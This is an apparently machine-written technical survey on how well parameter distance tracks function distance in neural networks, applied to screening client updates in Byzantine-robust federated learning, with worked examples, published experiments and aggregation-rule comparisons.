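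$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A small step in the direction $(b, a)$ changes the function by $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/3}$ per unit of length, which is 0.82 at (1, 1) and 57.7 at (100, 0.01). To first order, a small step in the direction $(a, -b)$ does not change the function at either point.

The approximation becomes less accurate for longer steps. From (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), it predicts a function distance of 0.115, and the true value is 0.121. From (1, 1) to (2, 2), it predicts 1.15, but the true value is 1.73. From (1, 1) to (2, 0), it predicts no change, although the output drops to zero everywhere and the function distance is 0.58.

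Large networks have many directions in parameter space that have little effect on their outputs. Suppose a server runs a model with ten outputs on a probe set of 100 inputs, which gives 1,000 output values. To first order, at most 1,000 independent directions can affect those values. If the network has 200,000 parameters, there are at least 199,000 independent directions in which a small step barely changes them, although it may change the outputs for inputs outside the probe set.

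Parameters also differ in how often they matter. Suppose a model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 in half of all photographs and $x_2$ is 1 in one photograph out of 10,000. Both are otherwise 0. Adding 0.1 to $w_1$ changes the function by 0.071, and adding 0.1 to $w_2$ changes it by 0.001. Neither rescaling nor reordering causes this difference. A client whose photographs all contain the rare feature might change $w_2$ a lot while hardly changing the model's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

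### What a bound on the outputs can guarantee

Mathematicians can prove that sufficiently small parameter changes have small effects. A Lipschitz bound has the form

$$\lVert f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta') \rVert \;\le\; C\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert ,$$

where $C$ depends on the input and on limits to the size of the network and its weights. Gonon and colleagues quote a known constant for fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which applies when the parameter distance is the largest change to any single parameter:

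$$C = (W\lVert x\rVert_\infty + 1)\,W L^2 R^{L-1}.$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $W$ is the largest number of units in a layer, $\lVert x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute input value, and $R$ is an upper limit on the total size of the weights coming into any unit.

This constant is far too large to be useful. For a network with three layers, at most 200 units per layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and $R = 10$, $C$ is about 36 million. If no parameter changes by more than 0.001, the bound guarantees only that the total change in the outputs is less than 36,180. Yet any two such networks with ten outputs differ by at most 20,000 in total, whatever their parameters. To guarantee a total change below 0.1, the server would have to reject any update that moved a parameter by more than about three billionths. Gonon and colleagues prove a tighter bound that reduces 36,180 to 12,000, which is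 still too large to be useful in practice.

The bound also works in only one direction. It limits how different two functions can be when their parameters are close, but models with distant parameters can still have similar or identical functions. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, asked whether, once the symmetries are removed, two networks that compute nearly the same function can always be rewritten so that their parameters are close.

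Two networks that compute almost the same function can have parameters that are far apart, even after allowing for different ways of writing the same network. Berner and colleagues give an example with two inputs and a single hidden unit. The first network has incoming weights (10, 0) and outgoing weight 0, so it always outputs zero. The second outputs $0.001\max(0, x_2)$, which is almost the same for inputs between 0 and 1. To compute this function, its hidden unit has to ignore $x_1$, so its first incoming weight must be 0. The second network is therefore at least 10 away from the first, however it is written. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, Berner and colleagues prove that close functions do have close parameters in some version of the second network, if the weights satisfy conditions that exclude such cases and the functions are close in their slopes as well as their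 values. A slope difference of 0.0001 then means that some version of the second network has no parameter more than 0.04 away from the first.

Small parameter changes can also reverse a model's decisions. *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two-class classifiers with six parameters. Two classifiers separated by a parameter distance of 0.283 disagreed on 85% to 91% of inputs, depending on the input distribution, while two separated by 3.959 disagreed on 8% to 14%. Wu and colleagues chose an extreme case, in which the first two classifiers lie close to a network whose parameters are all 1. That network gives both classes the same score for every input, so a small parameter change is enough to determine which class scores higher. The disagreement rate is also a stricter measure than the average squared difference between outputs,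 because it counts every difference in predicted class, even when the scores are almost equal.

Gonon and colleagues remove one source of the problem, rescaling, by comparing products of weights instead of individual weights. Each product multiplies the weights along one path from an input to an output. The two-parameter network has only one path, with product $ab$. The distance between (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) becomes zero, because both networks compute the same function. The distance between (100, 0.01) and (100, 0.151) becomes 14.1, exactly the difference between their outputs at $x = 1$. The new bound requires every parameter to have the same sign in both networks, or to be zero in one of them. A small enough training step normally satisfies this.

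Path products have drawbacks for comparing clients, though. They still depend on the order of the units, so swapping the units in the two-unit network above turns the products (2, −3) into (−3, 2). Large networks also have far too many paths to list. Gonon and colleagues have a fast shortcut, but it is guaranteed to be exact only if every path product in one network is at least as large, ignoring signs, as the corresponding one in the other. That condition holds after pruning, but there is no reason to expect it of two clients that have trained separately, so for them the shortcut gives only a lower limit on the distance. The method also doesn't cover attention, a component of most language models.

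### Clients that start from the same parameters

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, concludes that directly comparing the parameters of ReLU networks is unreliable, because units can be rescaled and reordered without changing the network's function. The paper instead compares when each unit is active, and lists federated learning as one application of this method. But these symmetries cause the most trouble when networks are trained independently, whereas federated clients start every round from the same parameters. In decentralised federated learning, devices exchange information only with their neighbours and have no such common starting point. Taya, Nishio and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized and Model-Free Federated Learning*, therefore analyse convergence by function distance, which also allows devices to use networks of different designs.

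Ordinary training from a shared start limits rescaling. In the two-parameter network, let $g$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the product $ab$. One step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $-\eta g b$ to $a$ and $-\eta g a$ to $b$, which gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)(a^2 - b^2).$$

When steps are small, $a^2 - b^2$ hardly changes. A client that starts at (1, 1) keeps $a$ and $b$ equal, so it cannot reach (4, 0.25) through small steps. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) discusses similar conserved quantities in other networks. For low-rank adapters, the corresponding quantity is $B^\top B - AA^\top$. If it is a multiple of the identity matrix, rotating the factors leaves it unchanged, which may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found rotations worth correcting. Optimisers that choose a separate step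 size for each parameter do not generally conserve these quantities, and an attacker who writes an update by hand can ignore them.

Swapping units is even less likely, because each unit would have to move all the way to the other's position during local training. In relevant experiments reported in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen moment, and slightly changed the parameters of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, and measured the loss barrier between them. This is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between the two sets of parameters exceeds the interpolated loss of the two ends.

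A barrier could appear just because the two copies had ended up with their units in different orders. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by reordering the units of one copy to bring its parameters as close as possible to the other's, and the barriers did not shrink. In earlier work on networks with different random starts, the same kind of matching had reduced barriers to some degree. Kwok and colleagues think a better matching is unlikely to have found hidden permutations, and they conclude that the copies had learned different functions. They add that this matching generally does little to reduce parameter distance either.

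The copies in the experiment trained on the same data for a full training run, whereas federated clients train on different data for one round. A single round gives units less time to change places, but different data could push clients' models further apart than a tiny perturbation would. Still, the result makes permutation a poor explanation for most of the mismatch between parameter distance and function distance in ordinary federated learning. The main objection to parameter distance must therefore be that outputs are more sensitive to parameter changes in some directions than in others.

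Kwok and colleagues also found evidence that equal parameter changes can have unequal effects. They compared random changes with changes of the same length in the direction of a training step. At the very start of training, both kinds led to high barriers. Later, the networks withstood random changes better than changes in the training direction.

The timing of a change also mattered a great deal. At the start, changing one weight was enough to send the copies towards different solutions. The same changes had much less effect once 0.5% of the training was over, and after the halfway point only changes of about a tenth of the network's initial scale produced a barrier. Pretrained networks were generally far more stable than randomly initialised ones, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable during fine-tuning. (In fine-tuned language models, parameter distance also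 had little or no correlation with loss barriers.)

### When parameter distance is a fair guide

If local training is short enough for the Jacobian approximation to hold, a shared start allows the server to use the same matrix $M$ for every pair of clients:

$$d_{\text{func}}(i,j)^2 \approx (\Delta_i - \Delta_j)^\top M\,(\Delta_i - \Delta_j).$$

Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest values of $v^\top M v$ for vectors $v$ of length 1 in the directions in which clients differ. Then, approximately,

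$$\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}\; d_{\text{param}}(i,j) \;\le\; d_{\text{func}}(i,j) \;\le\; \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\; d_{\text{param}}(i,j).$$

How badly parameter distance can misrank clients by function distance depends on the ratio $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$. If the ratio is 4, a client that is more than twice as far away as another in parameters must also be further away in function. If the ratio is 10,000, parameter distance guarantees the order only when one client is more than 100 times as far away as the other.

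Parameter distance is therefore most trustworthy when clients have IID data and take few, small steps from a global model that is past its unstable early phase. Honest clients then differ mainly because they drew different examples by chance, so no client is particularly likely to move in an unusually sensitive or insensitive direction. With non-IID data, a client with rare photographs may move far in directions that hardly change the model's outputs on other clients' inputs, while another client moves a short way in a direction that changes the outputs on nearly all of them. Longer local training also makes parameter distance less reliable, because the matrix $M$ at the shared starting point describes clients' models less accurately as they move away from it.

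## Experiments that compare parameter distance with function distance

Most of the direct evidence on how closely parameter distance follows function distance in real networks comes from outside federated learning. Researchers have followed single networks through ordinary training and compared networks trained separately on the same data. None of the experiments below had clients with different datasets, so their results apply only indirectly to a federated server.

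### Estimating function distance from a sample

With a probe set of $N$ inputs, the server's estimate of the squared function distance is

$$\hat d_{\text{func}}(i,j)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert f_i(x_k) - f_j(x_k)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Each model has to process each input only once. With 100 clients and 400 inputs, that makes 40,000 predictions, and the server can then compare all 4,950 pairs of clients from the stored outputs.

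The precision of the estimate depends on how much the squared differences vary between inputs. If their mean is $m$ and their standard deviation is $s$, the average over $N$ inputs has a relative standard error of $s/(m\sqrt{N})$, and taking the square root roughly halves it. If $s = m$, 400 inputs give an error of about 5% for the squared distance and 2.5% for the distance. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a network's size alone does not make a larger sample necessary.

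Benjamin and colleagues found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that a few hundred images were usually enough to estimate function distance to within a few percent. They needed nearly 1,000 to compare a network with itself one epoch (one pass over the training data) later. Estimating the distance from the initial network also took more images early in training, because the differences varied more from image to image relative to their average. Between single training steps, the standard deviation grew in proportion to the distance, so a fixed number of images gave about the same percentage error for short and long moves.

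These figures cover only sampling error. The images came from the distribution the network was trained for, and a server may have no such images. Even with the right distribution, a small sample can miss rare behaviour. The backdoored model described at the start differs from a clean model on one input in 10,000. A random sample of 400 inputs would contain no trigger 96% of the time, and the estimated distance would then be zero.

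For some networks, function distance can be computed without a sample of inputs. The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, whose inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The function distance between two such models is exactly $\lVert w - w' \rVert_2$, the same as their parameter distance. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends this idea to multilinear networks, for which the average product of two models' outputs over normally distributed inputs can be computed exactly from their weights. The weights have to be combined into one large array first, so this is not a plain parameter distance. The result does not cover ReLU networks, and its assumption of normally distributed inputs does not hold for photographs.

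### Other measures of a difference in outputs

When a model's outputs are probabilities, researchers often compare them in other ways. Let $p_c(x)$ and $q_c(x)$ be the probabilities that two models give to class $c$ for input $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation are

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_c p_c(x)\log\frac{p_c(x)}{q_c(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c(x) - q_c(x)| .$$

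The disagreement rate, a simpler measure, is the fraction of inputs on which the two models choose different classes. These measures can lead to quite different judgments of the same pair of models, as some examples with one input and two classes show.

| First model | Second model | Function distance | TV | KL | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.283 | 0.20 | 0.116 | Yes |
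| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.283 | 0.20 | 0.081 | No |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.028 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | No |

KL divergence also depends on which model comes first. Swapping the two models in the top row changes it from 0.116 to 0.154.

Over many inputs, the measures are more closely related than the table suggests. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 language models with 802 copies altered in ways such as rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing layers and adding random noise. Felicio gave each original and its copy the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at each position. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29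 for 95% of the copies.

KL divergence was harder to translate into a share of changed tokens. If an alteration shifts the outputs by a small amount $\epsilon$, the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, but KL divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$. The share of changed tokens was therefore roughly the square root of the KL divergence times a factor that ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At an average KL divergence of 0.01, between 1.3% and 5.7% of the tokens could have changed.

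Much of this range comes from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another a quarter of the tokens have 0.04 and the rest have none. Both averages are 0.01. But the average square root is 0.1 in the first text and 0.05 in the second, so the first should have about twice as many changed tokens.

This problem matters little when a server compares clients in one round on one probe set. For any given model and text, nine kinds of alteration followed nearly the same curve, so ranking the copies by KL divergence would give almost the same order as ranking them by changed tokens. But a KL threshold tuned on one probe set could be badly wrong for another. It is also unclear whether this pattern extends to attacks, because most of Felicio's alterations disturbed the leading tokens much as random noise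 does, and an attacker who wants to change particular answers would not choose a random direction.

Wu and colleagues point out that the disagreement rate obeys the triangle inequality, so the disagreement between two models is at most the sum of their disagreements with any third classifier. If the third classifier is always right, a model's disagreement with it is the model's error rate. Two models with error rates of 1% can therefore disagree on at most 2% of inputs, however different their parameters are.

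One of the published disagreement rates for the six-parameter classifiers described above needs correcting. The paper reports that the two classifiers 0.283 apart disagree on 91% of uniformly distributed inputs, but the listed parameters imply 58%. One classifier always picks the first class, while the other picks it only when the first input, which ranges from −3 to 3, is below −0.5. The same calculation for the pair 3.959 apart gives 8%, which matches the published figure. The closer pair still disagrees far more often, but the gap is smaller than the paper reports.

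### One network during training

Benjamin and colleagues claim that parameter distance and function distance are not consistently correlated. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two fully connected layers. During training, they measured how far the network's parameters and class probabilities had moved over three lengths of time.

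| Models compared | Relation between the two distances |
|---|---|
| Before and after one training step | Positive late in training, weaker early on |
| Before and after one epoch | Negative for most of training |
| The initial network and each later one | Positive, but with a changing slope |

The paper concludes that there is "not a consistent positive correlation" between the two distances. This is a weaker claim than saying that they are uncorrelated. In two of the three comparisons, a larger change in parameters generally went with a larger change in outputs, at least for part of the training. The paper presents these relations as scatter plots rather than correlation coefficients, so it does not establish how strong they were.

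The ratio of function distance to parameter distance changed in the same way at all three scales. Early in training, a given change in the parameters had a large effect on the outputs. The effect became smaller as training went on, and the ratio settled near epoch 60, around the time the test error levelled off. Even then, the network's parameters and outputs kept changing from one epoch to the next.

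A falling ratio of function distance to parameter distance can produce a negative correlation between the two, even if longer moves have larger effects at any given moment. Suppose the parameters move by 1 during an early epoch, when each unit of movement changes the function by 0.3. In a later epoch they move by 2, but each unit changes the function by only 0.1. The parameter distance has doubled, while the function distance has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2.

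This limits how far the negative correlation applies to federated learning. A federated server compares clients that started from the same global model in the same round, whereas the experiment compared moves that started from different points in training. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the client whose parameters move furthest usually changes its behaviour least. Because the ratio fell during training, a fixed limit on parameter distance would allow larger changes in behaviour early in training than later, even if nobody attacked the model. The ratio was steady after epoch 60, which suggests that parameter distance becomes a better guide once a model has nearly finished learning. However, the experiment used one network and one dataset, and clients with non-IID data may move in directions that training on the full dataset would never have produced.

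Batch normalization adjusts a layer's intermediate values to a standard average and spread, which makes the outputs less dependent on the scale of the weights. Without it, the parameters had to change more to produce the same change in function. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, reduced the distance they travelled, especially late in training. The function distance between epochs decreased over the course of training with weight decay but increased without it. The ratio between parameter distance and function distance changed during training in every version.

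Benjamin and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with a similar network. Most of the change in the network's function happened within the first epoch. The relation between parameter distance and function distance changed at around the same point, when the test error levelled off. The timing was very different from CIFAR-10, but in both cases the relation changed when the network had done most of its learning.

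In another experiment, they trained the same network design from three random starting points, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. After each epoch, they saved the parameters and the outputs on a fixed set of validation images. They then drew a map of the parameters and a map of the functions, in which the distances between points approximated the measured ones. On the parameter map, the three networks started far apart and moved further apart. On the function map, they started at nearly the same place and followed nearly the same path through early training before separating. All three eventually fit the training images perfectly and classified about 50% of new images correctly.

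The common starting place probably arises because untrained networks have not yet learned to tell the classes apart. The shared path is more informative because it shows that the networks learn similar things in a similar order, even as their parameters move further apart. A server that received these three models could not detect their similarity from the parameter distances. Federated clients start from a common model, though, so the two maps should differ less for them.

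Benjamin and colleagues also tried a training rule that penalises each step for the change in outputs it causes. If the length of a step determined its effect on the outputs, this penalty would add little to a limit on step length. The rule improved on plain gradient descent for a recurrent network that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time. On CIFAR-10, it helped early in training but gave no overall advantage at the end when both methods used the same step size. These results are only loose evidence about the two distances, since a penalty can improve training for other reasons.

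### Loss barriers between trained networks

In a larger set of experiments, the copying experiments described above, Kwok and colleagues measured both the parameter distance and the loss barrier between each pair of copies at the end of training. The relation between the two varied greatly across kinds of network.

| Network | Training | Relation between parameter distance and loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
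| ResNet-20, an image classifier | From scratch on CIFAR-10 | Strong |
| ResNet-50, a larger image classifier | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Similar to ResNet-20 |
| ViT, an image transformer | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Weak or absent |
| BERT, a language model | Fine-tuned on five language tasks | Weak or absent |
| OLMo-1B, a language model | Fine-tuned on school mathematics problems | Clearer, closer to ResNet-20 |

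For ResNet-20, the barrier grew roughly exponentially with parameter distance. For BERT, there was almost no correlation on two of the tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question and whether a sentence is grammatical. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the relation may exist only in smaller models. But OLMo-1B, the largest model they tested, with about a billion parameters, did show a correlation. This counts against their explanation and is an exception to their statement that fine-tuned language models show little or no correlation. The difference between the BERT and OLMo-1B results remains unexplained.

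Even for the image classifiers, parameter distance was an unreliable guide to the loss barrier, since copies could evidently drift far apart during fine-tuning with little or no rise in the loss between them. The ResNet-50 copies that went from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 after the longest pretraining ended up about 39 apart, with a barrier of 0.00. In the opposite direction, copies ended up about 68 apart, and the barrier was at most 0.01 for all but the largest initial disturbances. The size of the disturbance barely affected the final distance. When copies went from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a disturbance of one hundred-thousandth of the network's initial scale led to a distance of 39.4, and one 100 times as large led to 39.5.

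A loss barrier, however, depends on models between the two ends, which may never be used, whereas function distance compares the outputs of the two ends themselves, so either can be large when the other is zero.

Two networks can have a barrier between them even when their function distance is 0, as in the example above with two swapped hidden units. Both versions output $-x$, but the network halfway between them outputs $2x$. Suppose the correct answer is $-x$, $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the loss is the average squared error. Both versions then have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 3, so the barrier is 3.

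The opposite case occurs with the model $f(x) = wx$ on the same inputs, where the correct answer is $x$. The version with $w = 0$ always outputs zero, and the version with $w = 2$ outputs twice the correct answer. Both have a loss of 1/3. The model halfway between them has zero loss, so there is no barrier, but the function distance between the two versions is $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15.

The second case also occurs in trained networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined networks with no significant barrier between them. The distance between their parameters was large relative to the length of their training paths. Unless the networks fitted the data perfectly, they shared only some of their correct predictions.

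Barriers carry some information about what networks compute. Kwok and colleagues also compared the networks' representations, or internal activations, on 1,000 inputs. Pairs with higher barriers generally had less similar representations, both for ResNet-20 and for BERT on the question-answering task, though even pairs with a barrier of zero differed somewhat. Parameter distance was almost uncorrelated with the barriers on the question-answering task, so it does not seem to have reflected a real difference between the BERT models, although similar representations are not the same as similar outputs.

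### Fifty networks with nearly the same predictions

The clearest example of large barriers between similar functions comes from number theory. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers, each with about 500,000 parameters, to sort elliptic curves (a family of cubic equations) into two classes. The networks had the same design and training data but started from different random parameters. Konda compared all 1,225 pairs on curves the networks had not trained on.

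On average, two networks gave the same answer for 99.2% of the curves, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. But networks on the straight line between two of them often classified the curves poorly. Konda measured barriers in accuracy instead of loss, as one minus the lowest accuracy on that line. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. The lowest accuracy was therefore only about 44% on average, which is worse than random guessing on two classes of nearly equal size.

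The high agreement is largely a result of the networks' accuracy. Each network was right on about 99.1% of the curves, so by the triangle inequality any two had to agree on at least 98.2%. The observed agreement of 99.2% also lets us estimate how many mistakes the networks shared. With two classes, two networks disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If each is wrong on 0.9% of the curves and they disagree on 0.8%, both must be wrong on about 0.5%. Each network therefore shared more than half of its mistakes with a typical other network. If the mistakes had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on fewer than one curve in 10,000.

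Konda did not measure parameter distance, or reorder or rescale the networks' units before drawing the lines between them. Since the networks had different random starts, some of the barriers probably come from units being in different positions. The experiment shows that a barrier is a poor test of whether two independently trained networks make the same predictions, but it provides much less evidence about clients that have just started from the same global model. An agreement rate also does not measure how confident the networks are, so their function distances could vary more than their choices do.

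### Predicting changes on other inputs

A server usually has to measure function distance on inputs that differ from the clients' own. Its measurements are more useful if a change in outputs on one set of inputs helps predict changes on others. Research on forgetting, in which a network gets worse at an old task as it trains on a new one, provides some indirect evidence about this.

Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on eight versions of MNIST in succession, each with the image pixels in a different order. To protect the earlier tasks, they stored 1,024 old examples and penalised changes to the network's outputs on them. This preserved the first task better than retraining on the same examples did, and better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that seem important for the old tasks. It did worse than synaptic intelligence, which also penalises such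 changes. Controlling outputs on a sample of old inputs therefore protected behaviour on other inputs from the same tasks, but penalising parameter changes could work as well or better if they were weighted well.

The stored examples came from the tasks they were meant to protect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried something harder, which was to predict forgetting of an old task from outputs on the new one. They first trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. Then they continued training on the digits alone, in several ways, and measured how much accuracy the network lost on clothing.

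The KL divergence between the network before and after this extra training, measured only on digits, predicted forgetting on clothing very well. A curve fitted to it accounted for 96% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of parameter change predicted forgetting much less accurately. The sum of the absolute changes had an $R^2$ of 0.34. A Euclidean distance weighted by Fisher information reached 0.58, as did the spectral norm, which measures how strongly a change in a weight matrix can stretch its input.

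The relation also held in a more demanding test. Because any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, many different sets of training labels allowed perfect accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these sets would change the network's outputs least, as measured by KL divergence. Training on that set caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. In experiments with language models, the relation was weaker but still strong, with the fitted curve accounting for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

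Other researchers found a weaker link in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of performance on other tasks ($R^2$ of about 0.27 for a linear fit). The KL estimates came from only 100 examples, so sampling error may have weakened the correlation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), KL divergence had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting after training on one dataset. After training on biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative, meaning that models whose outputs changed more on the training data tended to forget less. Each of these correlations is based on only six trained models, so one unusual model could reverse the sign.

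## What goes wrong when parameter distance is used to detect bad updates

A server that screens updates by parameter distance flags more honest clients when its threshold is stricter and lets through more harmful updates when it is looser. Non-IID data makes both errors more likely. According to the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), such data spreads honest updates out, so a robust rule may reject useful updates from unusual clients and accept malicious ones that resemble honest outliers.

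### Honest clients that look like outliers

Clients' models can drift apart even when they train on identical data. Han and colleagues trained five clients on the same CIFAR-10 images, starting from the same ResNet-18 image classifier, but gave each client the images in a different random order. For each layer, they tracked the parameter distances between clients relative to their values after the first epoch. They also ran test images through each model and recorded how far apart the hidden layers placed every pair of images. By this second measure, two models are similar if they place the same images close together, even if their units are in a different order.

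The parameter distances grew as training went on. The differences between the clients' representations hardly changed, and sometimes shrank.

In a second experiment, two of ten clients trained on flipped labels. Han and colleagues divided the distance among honest clients by the distance between honest and malicious ones, so the malicious clients stand out less as this ratio rises toward 1. The ratio rose as training continued when they compared parameters, and it was far lower when they compared representations.

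Random drift alone could cause such a rise. Suppose each client's parameters drift by a random amount of typical length $s$, and flipped labels add a fixed shift of length $D$. In a large network the random parts are nearly at right angles, so the ratio is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{2s^2 + D^2}} .$$

With $s = 1$ and $D = 3$, the ratio is 0.43, so a malicious client is 2.3 times as far from an honest client as another honest client is. If $s$ grows to 3 and $D$ stays at 3, the ratio rises to 0.82, and the malicious client is only 1.2 times as far away.

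In the third experiment, which used 20 clients and non-IID data, updates after 100 rounds varied much more between clients in the early layers of the network than in the last ones. A single Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences from all layers, so the early layers can dominate it. Suppose two layers have 1,000 parameters each, and honest clients typically differ by 0.1 per parameter in the first and by 0.01 in the second. The squared distance is then 10 + 0.1. If a client's differences in the second layer are three times as large, the squared distance rises to 10 + 0.9, and the distance itself increases by only 4%.

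These experiments support only a modest conclusion. Han and colleagues write that models with similar parameters do not necessarily compute similar functions, but they report no correlation coefficient, and all three experiments used ResNet-18. Their representation measure also differs from function distance, because two models can arrange images the same way in their representations and still label them differently. The five clients also trained separately for many epochs, whereas clients in the paper's main experiments train for only one epoch before the server combines their updates, which leaves less time for drift.

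Non-IID data makes honest updates differ systematically as well as randomly. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that they may form several separate groups when clients hold different classes. Krum may then switch between groups from round to round, or choose a bad update that lies between them.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and there are six honest clients, three sending the update (1, 2) and three sending (1, −2). With one assumed attacker, Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score. Every client scores 16, so the choice between the groups is arbitrary. Now suppose a seventh client has a software fault and returns the global model unchanged, an update of (0, 0). Each score now covers four neighbours. The honest clients score 0 + 0 + 5 + 16 = 21, and the faulty one scores 4 × 5 = 20.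 Krum therefore picks the faulty update and the model does not change, although all six honest clients agreed that the first parameter should rise by 1.

The benchmark study *SoK* (2025) lists 17 defences, ten of which assume some form of IID data.

Han and colleagues measured how performance depends on how unevenly the data is divided. They split CIFAR-10 among 20 clients using a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter means more uneven data. Four of the clients trained on randomly changed labels. The table gives the global model's accuracy in percent.

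| Dirichlet parameter | Plain average | Median | Geometric median | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.3 | 52.2 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 67.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| 1 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| 5 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 84.1 | 84.3 |

With fairly even data, Multi-Krum beat plain averaging by about 8 points. With the most uneven data, it led by less than 1 point, which is small compared with the variation of around 4 points between the last rounds. The median did 10 points worse than no defence. FoolsGold, which penalises clients for resembling each other, never exceeded 31% on any split, probably because random labels made the attackers' updates dissimilar, so the honest clients were the ones that resembled each other.

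*ProDiGy* (2025) reports a more extreme result for ten clients, three of them malicious. On a strongly non-IID split of CIFAR-10, the established robust rules often had a worst-case accuracy of about 10%, which is what random guessing would give. The paper's own rule, which scores updates by both proximity and dissimilarity, did better, so some of the failure comes from the particular rules and not from parameter distance itself. Giving the server a reference update does not remove the problem either. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) note in *KeTS* that FLTrust often misclassifies honest clients when its root dataset differs strongly from theirs.

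All these experiments used artificial splits, but *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data from real institutions: four hospitals with heart-disease records, six regions with cancer records and six centres with photographs of skin lesions. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a clipping rule all gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which had 6% of the training records. In the other two datasets, larger institutions tended to have less influence, with correlations between size and influence of −0.35 to −0.77. A large hospital with unusual patients can therefore lose influence when its data would be most useful.

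To measure the effect of losing a hospital, Malkani also paired each simulated attack with a run in which the attacking hospital was absent. Under rules that count every hospital equally, losing the largest hospital's honest data reduced accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points for heart disease and by 7.5 to 10.4 points for skin lesions. The attack changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points for heart disease and reduced it by 2.3 to 3.8 points for skin lesions. Wrongly excluding that hospital could therefore do several times as much damage as the attacks did.

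Weighting hospitals by dataset size can let one hospital determine the combined update. One skin-lesion centre held 53.4% of the images, so the weighted median always returned that centre's update. When that centre was the attacker, the rules that depended on data weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 points because of the attack itself.

Another remedy is to blend updates before applying a robust rule. In bucketing, the server averages random groups of clients and treats each average as one update. In nearest-neighbour mixing, it averages each update with those closest to it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) says that such blending helps with uneven data but requires more computation and can reduce the share of bad clients a rule tolerates. For example, if six clients are grouped in buckets of two, a single attacker contaminates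 one of the three averages, so the share of bad inputs rises from a sixth to a third.

### Harmful updates that look ordinary

A harmful update can pass a distance check if it is no further from the honest updates than they are from each other. It can still have a large effect on the model's outputs, because Euclidean distance ignores how the outputs respond to a change. Suppose an honest update moves each of 200,000 parameters by an independent random amount of about 0.001. Its length is about 0.45, but it typically moves the model by only about 0.001 in any one direction chosen beforehand. A harmful update of the same length could lie entirely along one direction to which the outputs are sensitive, moving the model about 450 times as far in that direction. Published attacks keep harmful updates within the normal range of distances to avoid detection.

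Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that this problem is worst near the end of training. They model late honest updates as noise, in which each of the $d$ parameters moves by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. An honest update then has an expected squared length of $d\sigma^2$, and for two honest clients

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_2^2 = 2d\sigma^2 .$$

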